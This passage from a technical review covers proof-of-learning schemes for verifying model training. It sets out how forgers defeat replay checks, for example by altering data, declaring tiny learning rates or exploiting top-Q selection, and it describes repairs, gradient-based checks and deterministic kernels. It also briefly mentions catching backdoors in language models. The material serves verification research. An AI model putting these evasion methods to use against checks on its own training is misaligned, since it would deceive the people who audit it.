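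These results mean that a verifier can't check a run by repeating it from start to finish and comparing the final weights. The final weights of an honest replay would be so far from the logged ones that no tolerance could separate the replay from an unrelated model. The verifier has to restart from logged checkpoints often enough that the errors don't build up.

However, the checkpoints need not be very close together. Jia and colleagues found that the normalized error was still well below 1 with one checkpoint per epoch. Many trainers already save that often, so the log would need no additional storage. For ResNet-20, saving once per epoch also gave smaller errors than the deterministic mode did over the whole run, without slowing training.

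But an error well below 1 is a lenient standard. Longer segments produce larger errors even when the trainer is honest, so the verifier has to raise the tolerance, which makes forgery easier. This is why Fang and colleagues insist that the verifier, not the trainer, must set the interval $k$. That may be difficult in an ownership dispute, because the verifier might not be involved until years after the training. Somebody would have to set a maximum interval in advance.

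With 12-step segments, the learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1. That is far above ordinary values, and training itself becomes unstable there.

### Why forgery was supposed to be expensive

So far the argument concerns honest logs. To serve as evidence, a log must also be difficult to fake, and Jia and colleagues argued that the noise helps with this. They describe a training step as

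$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_t) + z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the random error contributed by hardware and software. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a random quantity contains, in bits. If the noise at each step is independent and has entropy $H(z)$, then over $T$ steps the entropy of the run grows by $T \cdot H(z)$. Even one bit of entropy per step would allow about $2^{78{,}000}$ different paths for a run like theirs. A thief who repeats the training has practically no chance of landing on the owner's exact checkpoints.

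The thief doesn't need those exact checkpoints, though. Any sequence that ends at the stolen weights and passes the check will do. One way to get such a sequence is to work backwards from the stolen weights, looking at each step for earlier weights that would have led to the current ones. Leaving the noise aside, this means solving

$$W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(W_{t-1}) = W_t$$

for $W_{t-1}$. The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the unknown weights. Take a model with a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^4/4$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is $w^3$, so a step from $w = 2$ leads to $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$. To undo the step, the thief has to solve $w - 0.1w^3 = 1.2$. For a real network there is no formula for the solution, so the thief has to guess, compute the gradient, and improve the guess. Each guess costs about as much as a training step, so undoing a step costs at least as much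 as taking one.

The example also has more than one answer, because starting from about 1.65 or −3.65 leads to 1.2 as well. Jia and colleagues prove that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and more if several earlier states could have led to the same weights. They expect this to be true of deep networks but did not prove it.

A thief might still save computation by taking fewer and larger backward steps. Jia and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, undoing 50 steps in each of 35 trials. The reproduction error rose quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001, and even the smaller steps took at least ten times as much computation as training. Inverted sequences for the larger classifiers had normalized errors of 0.048 and 0.016, well above the 0.001 and 0.002 of honest single steps. A verifier with a tight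 tolerance would detect the difference, but one using the released code's default tolerance of 10 would accept both sequences. The starting weights reached by the inversion also did not look random, so the sequences failed the test of the first checkpoint.

The thief can also work forwards, training a fresh model while steering it towards the stolen weights. The splice described earlier is a crude version, which the verifier catches by the jump in the weights. A smoother version adds a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the target. The verifier would reject such a loss function, because it refers to weights that the trainer is not supposed to have yet. The thief can't easily hide the pull in the training data either, because the distance to the target doesn't depend on the training examples. Its gradient with respect to them is therefore zero and can't be used to work out how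 to change them. In the experiments, searching without gradients took far more computation than training.

The evidence therefore covers two families of forgery, one that reconstructs training backwards and one that steers it forwards, and it is incomplete for both. The paper only conjectures that numerical inversion always takes at least as much computation as training, and its case against steering is mostly experimental. The abstract's broader claim, that a forger needs to do at least as much work as training requires, does not follow from this evidence. A forger could, for instance, choose convenient checkpoints first and then look for data to connect them, as later attacks did. According to Fang and colleagues, a general proof would require knowing whether someone who has the final weights can find a valid path to them with less computation, which is an open problem in learning theory.

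### What changes when the noise can be removed

All of this dates from 2021, when Jia and colleagues took hardware noise as a given, though they suggested that better random-number generators might remove most of it. Donaghy and colleagues use such a generator, but they also had to make the hardware add numbers in a fixed order. As a result, anyone can replay a training step of Open-1B on a different kind of chip and get identical bits.

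Without noise, $H(z)$ is zero, and a given starting point, data order and settings produce only one sequence of checkpoints. A thief who obtained all of these could reproduce the owner's log exactly, though this would take as much computation as the original training. An ownership claim therefore has to rely on the date of publication and on keeping the inputs private. But the verifier can now set the tolerance to zero and reject a checkpoint that differs from the replay by a single bit. This helps an outsider worried about hidden data a great deal, because a few undeclared examples might move the weights by less than any tolerance workable with noise.

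Exact replay requires the trainer to prepare for it before the run starts, and many trainers will not have done so. *OVIG* and *SciCheck* still allow a tolerance for small differences between honest replays, because verifiers may use different devices and software.

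## False logs that pass a tolerance check, and the repairs

Any tolerance above zero accepts some checkpoints that the logged training did not produce. How much a forger can exploit this depends on the size of the tolerance and on who chooses the data, the settings and the segments to check. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described the first successful forgeries a few months after proof-of-learning appeared. Fang and colleagues, from the group that proposed proof-of-learning, then found forgeries that took much less computation.

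### Altering the data to fit invented checkpoints

The forger in these attacks has stolen the final weights $W_T$, has the training data, and wants a log that ends at $W_T$. In honest training, the data determine the next checkpoint. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the forger invents the checkpoints first and then alters the training examples until a replay appears to lead from each checkpoint to the next. The method comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, calculated changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

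The simplest version has only one false step. The forger trains a fresh model honestly for a while, reaching weights $\hat W$, and then adds noise $R$ to a batch $X$ so that a single training step $U$ jumps to the stolen weights:

$$d\big(U(\hat W,\, X + R),\; W_T\big) \le \delta$$

This did not work on CIFAR-10, where the false log had a normalized error of 0.28 after about as much computing time as honest training takes, compared with 0.03 for an honest log. Zhang and colleagues call this version a strawman. Fang and colleagues, who could not get it to converge either, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components. That comparison somewhat understates what the forger can change, because a whole batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values. Zhang and colleagues give a better reason.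 Gradient methods are good at making a loss small, but the forger needs the gradient to take one particular value.

The version that worked replaces the jump with many small moves:

1. Draw random starting weights, then rearrange them so that the largest goes where $W_T$ has its largest weight, the second largest where $W_T$ has its second largest, and so on.
2. Place invented checkpoints at equal distances along the straight line from these weights to $W_T$.
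3. Alter each batch until its gradient is almost zero, so that a replay hardly moves the weights.

The rearrangement shortens the line. It also doesn't change the result of the test on the starting weights, as long as the forger rearranges each layer separately, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the values in a layer, not their positions.

A replay from the invented checkpoint $\hat W_t$ ends at $W'_{t+k}$, while the log gives $\hat W_{t+k}$. The distance between them can't exceed the sum of two others:

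$$d(\hat W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \;\le\; d(\hat W_{t+k},\, \hat W_t) + d(\hat W_t,\, W'_{t+k})$$

The first term on the right is the gap between neighbouring invented checkpoints, and the second is the distance the replay moves. The forger controls both. If they add up to less than $\delta$, the segment passes, even though the replay does not move towards the next checkpoint.

Making a gradient small is easy, because it mostly means finding images that the model already classifies with near certainty. In a test on CIFAR-10, altering the images cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ten rounds of alteration are enough, so a forged step takes 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step. To take less computation than honest training, the false log must therefore have fewer than 78,000/31,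 or about 2,500, steps. In their timings the limit was somewhat higher, and logs of between 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed and took less time than honest training.

A faster variant alters all the batches in a segment together, as if the weights stood still while the verifier works through them. The extra error this causes is at most

$$\eta^2 \alpha \beta\, \frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 0.03 and 0.025 for these. With segments of 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, those averages give an extra error of about 0.04, although a strict guarantee would need the maximum values. This variant raised the limit on CIFAR-10 to 6,000 steps.

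Requiring a minimum number of steps would work for CIFAR-10, where the false log's 6,000 steps are only 8 percent of an honest run. But on a small subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, false logs of up to 18,000 steps took less computation than the honest run of 20,200. Inspecting the images would not help much, since the changes are invisible to the eye. The attack also worked when the forger used one half of CIFAR-10 and the owner had trained on the other half, so the verifier had no originals to compare with the altered images.

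### The reply from the scheme's authors

In their 2022 blog post, Fang and colleagues accepted that the scheme had weaknesses but objected to how Zhang and colleagues had tested it. The attack used segments of 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percent of the distance between unrelated models. The verifier should choose both numbers, and the attack on CIFAR-100 failed when the segments were 10 steps long. According to the later paper, a tight tolerance helps because the loss and its gradient never quite reach zero, however well the forger alters the images. This is because training software adds small constants to some calculations to keep them stable.

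They also noticed that even the honest logs in the attack paper had unusually small errors, which suggested that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked their logs on the same machine.

The objection about settings is right in principle, but segments of 100 steps were the default in the scheme's released code, which had an even looser default tolerance. Anyone who used the scheme with its default settings would have been vulnerable to false logs.

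Fang and colleagues also recommend that trainers publish hashes of their data instead of the data itself. A thief without the owner's data would then have to invent training examples from scratch, and they report that in unpublished experiments the search for suitable examples did not converge. Hashes give less protection against a thief who already has some suitable data, because that thief can alter the images before hashing them.

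### Updates smaller than the tolerance

The dispute over settings soon mattered less, because Fang and colleagues found a simpler forgery that works for any segment length. It relies on the same inequality, and the forger still interpolates between random starting weights and the stolen ones. The forger then logs a learning rate so small that $k$ steps cannot move the weights by more than a fraction of $\delta$, whatever the gradient. The training examples can be random, and the forger doesn't have to do any training.

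The only computation needed is the interpolation, which takes about as much per segment as running the model once on a batch. Fang and colleagues estimate that altering the data takes at least 43 such runs for every round of every step. With ten rounds, one forged step would take as much computation as about 144 honest ones, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of about 20 in the timings that Zhang and colleagues report. On either figure, declaring a tiny learning rate takes far less computation than altering the data.

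Shorter segments don't stop this attack, as some rough numbers for ResNet-20 show. Suppose that the forger's starting weights are at a distance of 70 from the stolen ones, and that the log claims the usual 78,000 steps:

| Steps per segment | Segments in the log | Distance between invented checkpoints | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 780 | 0.09 | 0.7 (one percent of the reference distance) |
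| 1 | 78,000 | 0.0009 | at least 0.07 (the largest honest error) |

When each segment is a single step, the verifier can use a much tighter tolerance, but the forged updates shrink even more. The smallest tolerance that still accepts honest logs is then almost 80 times larger than a forged update.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on both original classifiers, against a verifier who replayed every segment. They set the normalized tolerance at 0.008, less than a tenth of the value in dispute, and the errors stayed far below it throughout. The attack works because the scheme applies a single tolerance, based on the noisiest honest step, to updates of every size.

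In the original scheme, the trainer reports its own settings and the verifier has no rule for judging them. It therefore has no rule for rejecting a log in which a model learned to classify images at a learning rate of almost zero, though such a log would surely look suspicious. Setting a minimum learning rate would be awkward, because many honest runs lower the rate almost to zero towards the end.

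The attack is much less of a threat when a client has ordered the training. The client then fixes the learning rate and supplies the data, so the contractor can't declare a tiny learning rate or alter the images. The contractor can still deviate by up to $\delta$ in each segment, which may not be enough to fake a whole run but could hide a small manipulation in a real one.

### Real updates where the verifier will look

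Jia and colleagues had already acknowledged that a forger who knows $Q$ could exploit their rule of replaying only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, and Fang and colleagues showed how to do so at almost no cost. Their forger begins by interpolating one checkpoint per epoch between the random start and the stolen weights. At the beginning of each epoch it then performs $Q$ segments of real training with a large learning rate, and fills the rest of the epoch by interpolating to the next checkpoint. The log passes as long as

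$$\lVert \hat g_{\text{false}} \rVert < \lVert g_{\text{real}} \rVert$$

for every interpolated update $\hat g_{\text{false}}$ and every real update $g_{\text{real}}$ in the epoch.

This is easy to arrange because there are many more interpolated updates than real ones. With single-step segments, 390 steps per epoch and $Q = 5$, each epoch has 5 real updates and 385 interpolated ones. If each real update moves the weights by 1, together they move the weights at most 5. The interpolated updates have to bring the weights back and cover that epoch's share of the line, which takes only about 0.014 per update. The forger does 5 real training steps in every 390, or 1.3 percent of the training in an honest run.

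Fang and colleagues ran the attack with $Q = 5$, and the verifier picked the five real updates every time. A verifier who replayed more than five updates per epoch would have found false ones, unless the forger had planned for the larger number.

This attack works because the verifier replays only the largest updates, assuming they represent the rest, and so never replays the false segments. Making replay exact would not prevent it. The remedy is to choose segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log.

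### Valid training and first training

The forgeries described so far contain updates that the declared training would not produce. According to Fang and colleagues, proof-of-learning has to both detect such updates and establish precedence, meaning who trained the model first. In principle, a thief could steal a model and then construct a log that passes the validity check because every update in it is genuine.

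The scheme can establish precedence only if constructing such a log costs at least as much as training did. Fang and colleagues state the opposite case precisely. Let $C$ be the cost of making a log, and let $F$ be a method that takes the data and the final weights and returns a fully valid log ending at those weights. The method is cheap if, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[C(F)] < c \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[C(\text{honest training})] \quad \text{for some } c < 1$$

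Nobody knows whether such a method exists for deep networks. A network's loss has many low points, and many training paths may lead to each one. Knowing where one path ended might or might not make it easier to find another path to the same place.

A thief certainly can't expect to arrive there by chance. The reference distance between separately trained copies of ResNet-20, about 71, is greater than the length of the weight vectors themselves (about 55). The thief therefore has to use the stolen weights to guide the search, and Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing so:

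- **Reordering the data.** They took a thief's model and tested, for every training example, whether one step on that example would bring the model closer to the stolen weights. None did, either from a random start or after 200 epochs of training. With the simple update rule, a batch moves the weights by the average of what its examples would do separately, so no choice of batch could have helped.
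- **Inventing data.** They alternated between training the thief's model on synthetic examples and adjusting those examples to pull it towards the stolen weights. The two goals conflicted, and progress on one often undid progress on the other.
- **Changing the update rule.** They let the thief combine earlier updates in whatever proportions came closest to the target. The distance fell steadily, but after as much computation as honest training it was still well above zero.

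They conclude from these failures that methods that take little compute probably don't exist at present, but acknowledge that other attacks may. That caveat seems fair because the first test covers only single steps from the states they tried, and a path that at first led away from the target might still reach it later.

This could decide an ownership dispute, which is why Fang and colleagues fall back on the original scheme's timestamps. It hardly matters when a government is checking a developer's own run, because the developer did train the model.

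### A tolerance that grows with the update

A fixed tolerance fails against tiny updates because it doesn't shrink with them. Fang and colleagues therefore propose setting it separately for each segment. Let $g$ be the logged update, the difference between the segment's two checkpoints, and let $g'$ be the update that the verifier gets by replaying it. The segment passes if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min\big(\lVert g \rVert,\, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

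where $\alpha$ is a constant. This limits the difference in direction as well as in length. With $\alpha = 1$, the two updates can't be more than 60 degrees apart, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ they can't be more than about 6 degrees apart.

Suppose a forger places invented checkpoints 0.09 apart and declares a learning rate so small that the replay moves only 0.01. This passes under the fixed tolerance of 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, it fails because the tolerance is 0.01 and the error is at least 0.08. Raising the learning rate until the replay also moves 0.09 doesn't help. In a space with so many dimensions, random examples push the weights nearly at right angles to the line, so the two updates are about 0.13 apart, still above the tolerance of 0.09. To pass, the forger would need examples whose gradients point roughly towards the stolen weights, and finding them is close to the problem that made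 the single jump fail.

In experiments with $\alpha = 1$, the new rule rejected both the tiny-learning-rate forgery and the altered-data forgery. It accepted, in all five runs, an honest model trained at one hundredth of the usual learning rate, so small updates alone did not cause false rejections.

Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rule is optimal, and a value of 1 is clearly loose, since it allows an error almost as large as the update itself. That may not help a thief, but a developer who slips a few undeclared examples into each batch changes the direction of the update only slightly and could easily pass. The verifier needs the smallest $\alpha$ that lets honest runs pass despite their noise, and this value again depends on the hardware and software.

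*SciCheck* also measures errors relative to the update, and it sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own replays. Because the GPU's arithmetic was not repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs of a small image classifier. In one trial, the trainer stopped after 35 of a segment's 50 steps and logged those weights as the result of all 50. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The experiments covered models of up to 500,000 parameters and did not include logs forged to survive replay.

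*SciCheck* also tests a screen that needs less computation than replay, in which the verifier examines statistics that the trainer reports for each step, such as the size and spread of the gradient. This screen catches some crude tampering. If the trainer reverses the sign of a share $s$ of the gradient's entries, a measure of how far the entries agree in sign falls to about $(1-2s)^2$ of its normal value, or 16 percent when $s$ is 0.3. But the screen is nearly useless against invented training. When the trainer filled the missing part of a run with slightly altered copies of its own earlier statistics, no detector did much better than chance at telling the result from an honest run, and only replay exposed it.

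*PoTS* (2025), short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks a run during training, aiming to catch backdoors in language models early. After the trainer performs a step, the verifier repeats it and compares the two resulting models. The tolerance is a quantile of the distances the verifier observes across its own randomized training runs. If the tolerance were the 99th percentile, for instance, about 1 percent of comparisons as variable as the verifier's own would exceed it. The method suits a client who can follow a contractor's work as it happens, but it doesn't help in a dispute that begins after training has finished.

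### Comparing gradients instead of weights

All of these checks reduce the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance. *OVIG*, which is designed for fine-tuning by an outside contractor, instead compares gradients entry by entry. The verifier replays a segment as usual, then computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one at the weights the replay reached and one at the weights in the log.

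The reason for using gradients is that some errors in the weights matter more than others. If the logged and replayed weights differ by a small amount $\Delta$, their gradients differ by approximately

$$g(W + \Delta) - g(W) \approx H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. An error in a direction where the loss curves sharply produces a large difference in the gradient, while an equally large error in a flat direction produces very little. This cuts both ways. A change that hardly affects the loss on the chosen batch may go unnoticed, and a backdoor is meant to have no effect until its trigger appears.

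To set the limits, somebody first runs the declared training honestly for a short time and replays it on different GPUs. For each entry of the gradient, the largest difference between honest replays goes into a list. *OVIG* then takes percentiles of that list, from the 1st to the 100th, and multiplies each by three as a safety margin. A segment passes only if its own differences stay within the limit at every percentile:

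$$Q_p\big(|g'_j - g^*_j|\big) \le 3\, Q_p\Big(\max_{\text{honest}} |g'_j - g^*_j|\Big)$$

Here $g'_j$ and $g^*_j$ are the $j$-th entries of the gradients at the replayed and logged weights, and $Q_p$ is the $p$-th percentile over all entries. A second set of limits applies to relative differences. A manipulation breaks the limits near the 100th percentile if it changes a few entries a lot, even if it barely affects the average, and breaks the limits at lower percentiles if it changes every entry slightly.

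The calibration used nine NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU, and covered the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, an image classifier, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Limits set from the first 100 steps of a run, without the safety margin, wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. The rate is low because honest differences are usually largest early in training, so early limits tend to be loose for later steps.

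Limits calibrated in one setting, this time with the margin included, rarely rejected honest segments in another. Moving between three verifier GPUs caused no false rejections in 1,000 segments each, and changing the input length or the layers being trained caused at most one. Changing the dataset caused more, as limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments from a general instruction dataset, although limits calibrated on the instruction dataset rejected none from the mathematics problems.

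*OVIG* suggests checking 25 segments out of 500, and one failure is enough to reject the run. If each honest segment failed independently 1.1 percent of the time, about 24 percent of honest trainers would fail the audit. The financial penalties in *OVIG* assume that only 0.5 percent would, so a client with an unusual dataset would be wise to recalibrate.

*OVIG* first tested four dishonest shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and changing part of the input. It detected every instance, usually by a factor of hundreds or more, and rejected no honest segments in the same runs.

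A harder test involved a trainer who knows the limits and stays just inside them. At each step this trainer adds a second gradient, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example, and scales it up as far as the check allows. The examples were those where the model had only a narrow preference for the right answer. Without any check, the attack changed 86 percent of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in the other two models tested. Overall accuracy hardly moved in a longer run of the same kind, so testing the finished model would not have revealed the manipulation. With *OVIG*'s limits in place, the attack changed no answers. A check on the $\ell_2$ distance between weights did much worse, especially with long segments:

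| Steps per segment | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | *OVIG*, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 0% |

The first three columns of results show the share of attacks that passed the weight-distance check. The check's tolerance was the largest distance between two honest replays, so a tighter one would have rejected honest work.

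Long segments keep *OVIG*'s computation and storage overhead fairly low. *OVIG* models a run of a million steps that trains only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's four billion parameters, with a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. With 2,000 steps per segment and a committee of five verifiers replaying 5 percent of the segments, the check adds 14.3 percent to the computation of an unverified run, not counting the initial calibration. The trainer stores 46 GiB of evidence, compared with about 91 TiB if it saved every step. Training all of a large model's parameters with Adam would need far more storage.

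The result of zero successful attacks applies only to segments that the committee replays. *OVIG* excludes attacks on the optimizer's stored values, which a trainer could alter so that later updates go wrong while the weights at the checkpoint still look right. It also doesn't try to detect deviations that stay within the limits. In the adaptive test on Qwen3-4B, the typical deviation after 100 steps was about 0.0014 percent of the amount needed to change the answer. If deviations kept accumulating at that rate, they would reach about 14 percent of that amount after a million steps, but the experiments did not include an attack that long.

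## Making replay exact on the same hardware

A trainer can hide deviations within the verifier's tolerance, which is needed only because of numerical noise. If both sides use the same kind of GPU, software can remove that noise by adding numbers in the same order every time.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers as a few significant digits and an exponent, and they round the result of every addition to fit. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

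GPUs round in binary, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but computing $10^{20} - 10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The article also reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different answers.

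A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the order in which the hardware adds floating-point numbers. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ in the last digit of a few weights after one step, and training then amplifies the difference.

### Where the order varies

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. To add 100 numbers, a kernel might have five cores add 20 each and then combine the five partial sums. It can do this in the same order every time, so parallel work alone doesn't make results vary. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

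Atomic additions make results vary because each core adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this timing depends partly on where in memory a core's data is, since that affects how long the core takes to fetch it.

A system that generates text deterministically may still train nondeterministically, because computing a language model's gradients often involves atomic additions, while generating text normally does not. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identifies three places where the order of additions can vary during gradient computation. In attention, many cores add to the same gradients. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, several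 GPUs may write to the same memory buffer at once, and timing determines where each one writes. The third place is a matrix multiplication whose output is only 24 numbers wide, which the software divides among several cores when the batch is very small.

Kernel choice is another source of variation. Math libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose one based on the GPU and the matrix sizes. Some libraries time several candidates at the start of a run and keep the fastest, so a brief slowdown can change which kernel they use.

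The size of the matrices depends in turn on how many examples the GPU processes together. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row in a batch of 2,048 rows. Each calculation gave the same result every time it was run, but the two results for the row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million.

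This batch dependence has little effect when a verifier replays ordinary training with the logged batches, because the kernels receive matrices of the same size as in the original run. It can make the results differ if the verifier uses smaller microbatches to save memory. It also affects reinforcement learning, where the batch on a text-generating server depends on how many requests arrive together. Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens.

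The last source is communication between GPUs. In a large run, each GPU computes gradients on its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add these gradients over a network. They may pass partial sums around a ring or up a tree, and the order of addition depends on that arrangement and on the number of GPUs. If a run loses a machine and continues with fewer, it will round its sums differently, even on the same data.

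### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives identical bits every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives identical bits on different kinds of hardware.

A system can give identical results each time it runs on one type of GPU and still give different results on another. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and the libraries' deterministic settings, and the results still differed between types. One reason is that GPUs with different numbers of cores split up the same sum differently.

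A third property, batch invariance, means that the result for one example doesn't depend on how many others the GPU processes with it. The matrix multiplication above was deterministic but not batch-invariant. A verifier with the same GPU model and software as the trainer needs determinism, plus batch invariance wherever the batch size can change.

### Fixing the order

The first remedy is to use kernels that always add in the same order. PyTorch's deterministic mode does this where it can and stops with an error where it can't. Developers can also write their own kernels. For attention gradients, DeepSeek gives each core a separate buffer and then adds up the buffers in a fixed order. For mixture-of-experts layers, each GPU works out the order of its tokens in advance and writes to its own region of memory. For the narrow matrix multiplication, a second kernel adds up the pieces in a fixed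 order.

The next step is to use batch-invariant kernels. The simplest approach is to use one kernel configuration for matrices of every size, which made matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower in tests by Thinking Machines. Attention is harder because a kernel often divides a long text among several cores and chooses the number of pieces according to how busy the GPU is. Fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number solves this. For example, a kernel that chooses four pieces for a 1,000-token text puts 250 tokens in each, while a kernel with a fixed size of 256 always produces three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

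DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, because it isn't batch-invariant. *Detent* (2026), a system for generating text, still selects kernels automatically but prevents the batch from affecting the choice.

The trainer also needs deterministic collectives, the operations in which GPUs combine their data. DeepSeek's GPUs first exchange the gradients of the mixture-of-experts layers, and then each GPU adds up its share locally. *DeepSeek-V4* gives numerical accuracy as the reason, but a local sum is also easier to keep in a fixed order. Before the exchange, the software rounds these gradients up or down at random, so an exact replay would also need the same random numbers.

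Finally, the trainer has to pin its software versions, since an update may bring new kernels, which can change the results. The safest course is to save the complete software environment and put its hash in the log. Some updates don't change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that moving from NVIDIA's CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 left the results on an A100 GPU unchanged, because the update contained no new matrix kernels for that GPU.

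The same paper lists what someone repeating a computation has to match, including the GPU model, the attention code, the batch size and how the model is split across GPUs. Recording and matching these is often enough to make the libraries choose the same kernels again, but it can't make atomic additions repeatable.

### Testing a system before relying on it

With a tolerance of zero, a single nondeterministic kernel can make an honest trainer fail verification. The verifier therefore needs to test the system for nondeterminism, preferably before the run begins.

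Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times is a quick first check, but it covers only one kernel at one size. A better test starts from a full training state, runs a segment twice with the real model, batch size and cluster layout, and compares hashes of the full state after every step. The first step where the hashes differ shows where to look for the fault. The second run should use different GPUs of the same type and start after a reboot, since the verifier won't have the trainer's machines.

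Disturbing the timing also helps test whether replay is exact, because atomic additions may happen to finish in the same order on an idle machine. In an audit by Xia and colleagues, replays of honest steps still matched while another program was occupying part of the GPU's memory.

Comparing loss curves is a weaker test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that produced identical curves. This is good evidence of determinism, but a loss curve has only one number per step, so a small difference in the model's billions of weights might not show.

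The test also has to be long enough to expose rare faults. Suppose a fault randomly changes the result of one step in 700. A test of 2,100 steps would miss it about 5 percent of the time, and the replay of an honest 100-step segment would fail about 13 percent of the time. The verifier should therefore repeat a failed replay before accusing anyone. If its two replays differ, either the system isn't deterministic or a chip is faulty.

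### What exact replay costs

Xia and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B three times each and Qwen2.5-14B once, with 300 steps per run. They then replayed all 2,100 steps and got identical bits every time. The deterministic kernels changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points.

Steps took 9 to 11 percent longer in these runs and 13 percent longer in a separate benchmark, but only with sequences of 512 tokens. The cost rose steeply with longer ones:

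| System | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 7B model, 512 tokens | 13% |
| Xia and colleagues | The same, 1,024 tokens | 25% |
| Xia and colleagues | The same, 2,048 tokens | 50% |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Generating text with an 8B model | 62% |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Generating text, average | 34% |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | 276B model, workload not stated | Under 5% |
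| DeepSeek, 2026 | Training and generating text | "Minimal", no figure for training |

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the slowdown at 2,048 tokens was 77 percent. The likely cause is attention, which takes up more of the work as sequences get longer and is slow to compute without atomic additions. Hashing and saving the training state added less than 1 percent.

Pretraining often uses longer sequences (Open-1B's windows hold 4,097 tokens), so 9 to 13 percent is probably too low for pretraining with the same kernels. The 14-billion-parameter model needed only 64 GiB of memory, which one large GPU can supply, so the results probably don't cover communication between GPUs.

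Developers who write their own kernels report much less overhead. DeepSeek built deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, later training and text generation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases, and batch invariance adds almost no overhead to attention when the model generates text. But the description of the kernels gives no overall overhead figure for training and doesn't mention replaying a logged segment.

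The figure of under 5 percent comes from Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a 2026 announcement of a model with 276 billion parameters. For a while the new kernels were faster than the old ones, because the company had also rewritten the communication between GPUs. The new kernels were meant to make the training program and the text-generating program compute identical probabilities. That requires batch-invariant kernels and deterministic communication but not deterministic gradients, which the announcement doesn't mention. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much making replay exact would slow training.

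Still, developers have their own reasons to do most of this. DeepSeek uses determinism to trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model earned lower rewards in reinforcement learning when the training and inference programs used different kernels. If a regulator asked for replayable training, some developers would be extending what they already do.

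### A tolerance of zero

Exact replay reduces the tolerance to zero. Invented checkpoints joined by tiny updates no longer pass, because the declared training produces exactly one state and an invented checkpoint almost certainly won't match it. The verifier also catches small manipulations of a real run if it replays the segment that contains them. The comparison should cover the full training state, including the optimizer's moments.

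Exact replay also leaves an honest trainer less room for error, because an unrecorded driver update or a forgotten setting could produce the same mismatch as a forgery.

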